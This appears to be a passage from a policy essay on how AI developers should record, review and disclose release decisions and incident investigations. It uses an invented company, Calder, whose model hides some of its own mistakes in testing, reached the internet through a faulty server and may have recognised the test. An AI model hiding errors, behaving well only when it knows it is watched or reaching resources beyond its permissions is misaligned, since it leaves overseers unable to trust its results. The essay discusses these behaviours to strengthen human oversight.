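Brandes suggests a good test, which is whether someone who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Ten questions follow from this. Most are obvious, such as who decided and on what evidence, but three are easy to forget: what the decision does not establish, what must stay true for it to remain valid, and where someone can challenge it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns government use of AI, usefully adds that an agency that can't fix a weakness in a system should explain why it is using the system anyway and how it will respond if something goes wrong.

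An investigation report should identify the exact version of the model, its settings, and the tools and permissions it had. It should include the relevant parts of the logs, with personal information removed. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep the complete logs for investigators who need more. Those logs include the model's step-by-step reasoning, which can reveal a plan but doesn't always accurately show how the model reached its answer. The report should also record what people did, including who noticed the problem, whom they told, and who decided it was minor.

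Required fields don't guarantee useful answers. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had submitted to an EU database to explain why they had restricted an item. In 18, the free text gave no reason why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled a required field with the French word for "empty". A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its work, so the exact count is debatable, but the examples are still hard to dismiss.

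A company can fill in every box on a record without saying anything meaningful, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Software can reject records with blank boxes, but a person has to read the answers to catch meaningless ones. The regulator should therefore read a random sample of records and send back the bad ones. It should also compare records with one another, because a paragraph repeated across several records suggests that someone copied it without thinking about each case.

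*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded it. One described colleagues altering records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. The respondents were volunteers from many industries, so the figures can't predict what would happen at OpenAI or Anthropic.

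### Who writes, who objects and who signs?

The engineers who investigated should write the technical account, because they best understand what happened and the company needs the account to fix the problem. But they may be reluctant to blame a colleague or a boss. An outside investigator would be more independent but would know less and take longer. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident but needed six. Even then, they couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. A sensible compromise is for the company to write the first account and outsiders to check it against the original evidence.

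Anyone who objects to a decision should write the objection themselves, because a decision-maker might shorten it to "some concerns about testing", which could describe almost anything. The objector should say what evidence would settle the matter, which discourages people from objecting to everything just to protect themselves. The decision-maker should then reply in writing. Everyone else at the meeting should record whether they agreed, disagreed or hadn't read the evidence, so that nobody can later claim that people who said nothing supported the decision.

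Rosenbacke and colleagues propose having at least one challenger whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision. They compare the protection challengers need to that of workers on a Toyota production line, any of whom can pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished.

The technical lead should sign the record to confirm the facts, and the person with the power to stop the release should sign to accept responsibility for the reasons. If a committee signed instead, each member would have little responsibility. But fear of being held personally responsible may lead an executive to choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit this by judging whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not whether the decision turned out well.

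### How long should companies keep the records?

Decision records and investigation reports take up little space, so a company could easily keep them for as long as the model is in use and five years afterwards, the period Illinois chose for audit reports. Complete logs are larger and can contain customers' private information. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest keeping logs for a limited period by default, and for longer when the use is risky or an investigation begins.

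The privacy argument is weaker for internal tests, which may involve no customers. Calder could keep those logs until a year after release instead of deleting them after 30 days. It should also keep the exact model and test environment, because investigators may need to rerun the test.

### Who should read what?

The regulator should be able to read every record, but it doesn't need to keep copies of them all. A government office that stored every company's unfixed weaknesses would be an attractive target for hackers. The most dangerous details could stay at the company, where the regulator's staff could inspect them.

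Directors, including those who join later, should have access to the full documents. Employees who work on the affected system need the technical findings. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest a similar division for internal models, with broad summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted outsiders.

The hardest decision about access is which records people suing the company should get. Staff would be less candid if plaintiffs could get every document, but an injured person who got none might lack the facts. The rule could follow the aviation schemes and keep an engineer's report of a mistake or near miss out of lawsuits, but not a chief executive's reasons for releasing a model.

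Suppose Calder, an invented company, has to fill in a decision record for a model release. One test measures how often the model hides its own mistakes. In six of the test's 400 runs, the model used a faulty server to reach the internet, where anyone can read a description of the test.

| | What the regulator reads | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Release the model to paying customers on 21 October | The same |
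| **Reason for doubt** | In six runs, the model may have found out what the test was measuring | A fault affected one safety test |
| **Evidence** | The model hid a mistake in 3 of 400 runs (0.75%), none of them among the six. Calder's limit is 1%. Logs, model version and settings attached | The result was within Calder's limit, but the fault affected 6 of 400 runs |
| **Objection** | Peter Lund, safety lead: "It may have behaved well in those six runs because it recognised the test. In the worst case the true figure is 9 in 400, or 2.25%. We should delay for three weeks and repeat the test." | A member of staff asked for a three-week delay to repeat the test |
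| **Reply** | Without the six runs, the figure is 3 in 394 (0.76%). Engineers have fixed the server | Calder thought the other runs gave enough evidence |
| **Decided by** | Helen Marsh, chief executive, 12 October, 10.40 a.m. | Helen Marsh, chief executive, 12 October |
| **Not established** | That the model hides fewer than 1% of its mistakes in real use, or that no information passed between runs | That the model will perform as well in real use |
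| **What would reopen the decision** | A repeat result above 1%, or signs that information passed between runs | A worse result when Calder repeats the test |
| **Stopping and undoing it** | The duty manager can withdraw the model within an hour, and last practised on 2 October. Calder can't reverse what the model has already done | Calder can withdraw the model but can't reverse what it has already done |
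| **Where to challenge it** | Staff can go to the board's safety committee, and anyone can write to the regulator | The same |
| **Outcome** | Repeat test due by 9 November; result to follow | The same |

The regulator can see that Lund and Marsh agree on the arithmetic but disagree about six runs. It might ask why nobody repeated those six runs, which could have fitted into the nine days before release. A reader of the public version couldn't check the calculation but would know that there was a dispute, who settled it and when to expect the new result.

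Lund's name doesn't appear in the public version, but his colleagues will know who objected and some outsiders could guess, so he would still need legal protection against retaliation.

Calder might reasonably worry about being the first company to publish such a summary. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the disadvantage is small because the summary covers how the company is run, not what its models can do. Their argument holds for trade secrets but less well for reputation, since customers would read about a disputed test at Calder and nothing about its competitors. A law that applied to all large developers from the same date would solve this. Until then, a company could give full records to an outside evaluator and publish only the number of decisions, objections and changes of plan.

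### What should happen if there is no record?

A fine for missing records works only if a company expects having no record to cost it more than having a damaging one. Suppose Calder sees a one-in-four chance of a $30 million lawsuit, and thinks a candid record would raise its chance of losing from 40% to 60%. The record's expected cost is $1.5 million (0.25 × 0.20 × $30 million). If the regulator would notice a missing record only half the time, the fine would have to exceed $3 million for Calder to be better off keeping the record. California's AI law currently caps fines at $1 million per violation. A smaller fine would be enough for a company with good reasons for its decision, because the record would help its defence.

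For releases, it would be simpler to forbid the company to launch until it has filed the record, much as a drug maker can't sell a batch before its quality unit approves the paperwork. A launch ban wouldn't work for an investigation into a past event, so the regulator would still need fines, perhaps for each day that the record is late. Courts could also require a company without a record to prove that it had considered the risk.

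The penalty for a false record should be higher than the penalty for a missing one. Otherwise, a company that forgot to write a record would have a good reason to fabricate one.

### How could a company get round the rule?

A board could still ask to hear the findings orally, so the duty to report in writing should begin when an inquiry opens, whether or not anyone plans to write a report. The company would register the inquiry with the regulator within a few days, and a report would be due even if the board ended the inquiry early. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to register the WilmerHale review in December 2023 and report its findings in writing. A duty to investigate isn't enough by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that EU law requires providers of AI systems to investigate incidents but doesn't specifically require them to report the result.

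Executives could just talk instead of opening a formal inquiry. Embedded evaluators might hear about these conversations from staff, though Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that employees could move sensitive conversations to places evaluators can't observe. No rule will get every conversation written down, but the company would still have to produce a decision record before resuming work.

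If lawyers write the report, the company may claim privilege over it. The law can prevent this by specifying what a factual report must contain and requiring the company to send it to the regulator, which would clearly distinguish it from confidential legal advice. Lawyers could still give their advice in a separate document, and the law should state that filing the report doesn't waive privilege over that advice. Lawyers would probably still tone down the report, so each investigator should have the right to attach a statement that the lawyers can't change.

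Minutes written weeks after a decision are hard to detect, because anyone can type an earlier date. When it makes a decision, the company could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters even one word. The regulator could later confirm that the record existed by that date and that nobody had edited it since, without having to store the record itself.

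A fingerprint can't show that the original record was true. As Brandes points out, a false record can pass every automatic check, and human or machine readers may be little better at catching it. In *Hearsay* (2026), a study of records that an AI agent system wrote about its own work, three examiners identified what had gone wrong in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the records, and in at most 17% when they had only the finished code. But they didn't notice when someone had altered a record, and one examiner judged 11 of 14 honest records unfaithful. Checking whether a record is true requires evidence that its writer doesn't control, such as the monitoring system's logs or a private interview with the person who objected.

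A company might also define "decision" narrowly, calling a release a "preview" or expanding access a little each week so that no single step seemed to need a record. The law should define a decision by its effects. Giving a model to a new group of people, granting it more permissions or restarting it after a problem would all count, whatever the company called them. The regulator could then list the changes it can see from outside and ask for the record of each one.

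Finally, a company could have an AI model write all its records, but even plain minutes written this way can be wrong. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI tools that write doctors' notes. One note recorded a heart test as done when the staff were only arranging it. Another recorded that the doctor had fitted a thumb splint, when the doctor had only suggested it and immediately changed their mind. A similar tool at Calder might record that the executives had assessed the worst case when Lund had only mentioned it. Everyone at the meeting should have to check and correct the minutes before they become final.

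A long, accurate safety case that no human understands would be harder to deal with. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) would require the decision-maker to complete a "Personal Understanding Statement". They would have to show that they could explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it when the facts changed. They would also list what they didn't understand and say whether it mattered.

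For example, an evaluator could ask Marsh what would happen to the 0.75% figure if two more of the 400 runs turned out to be hidden mistakes. She should be able to work out that it would rise to 1.25% and exceed Calder's limit. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind but haven't yet tried them on a real decision-maker. A rule could start with something easier by requiring the signer to write the reasons without AI help and then answer an evaluator's questions about them.
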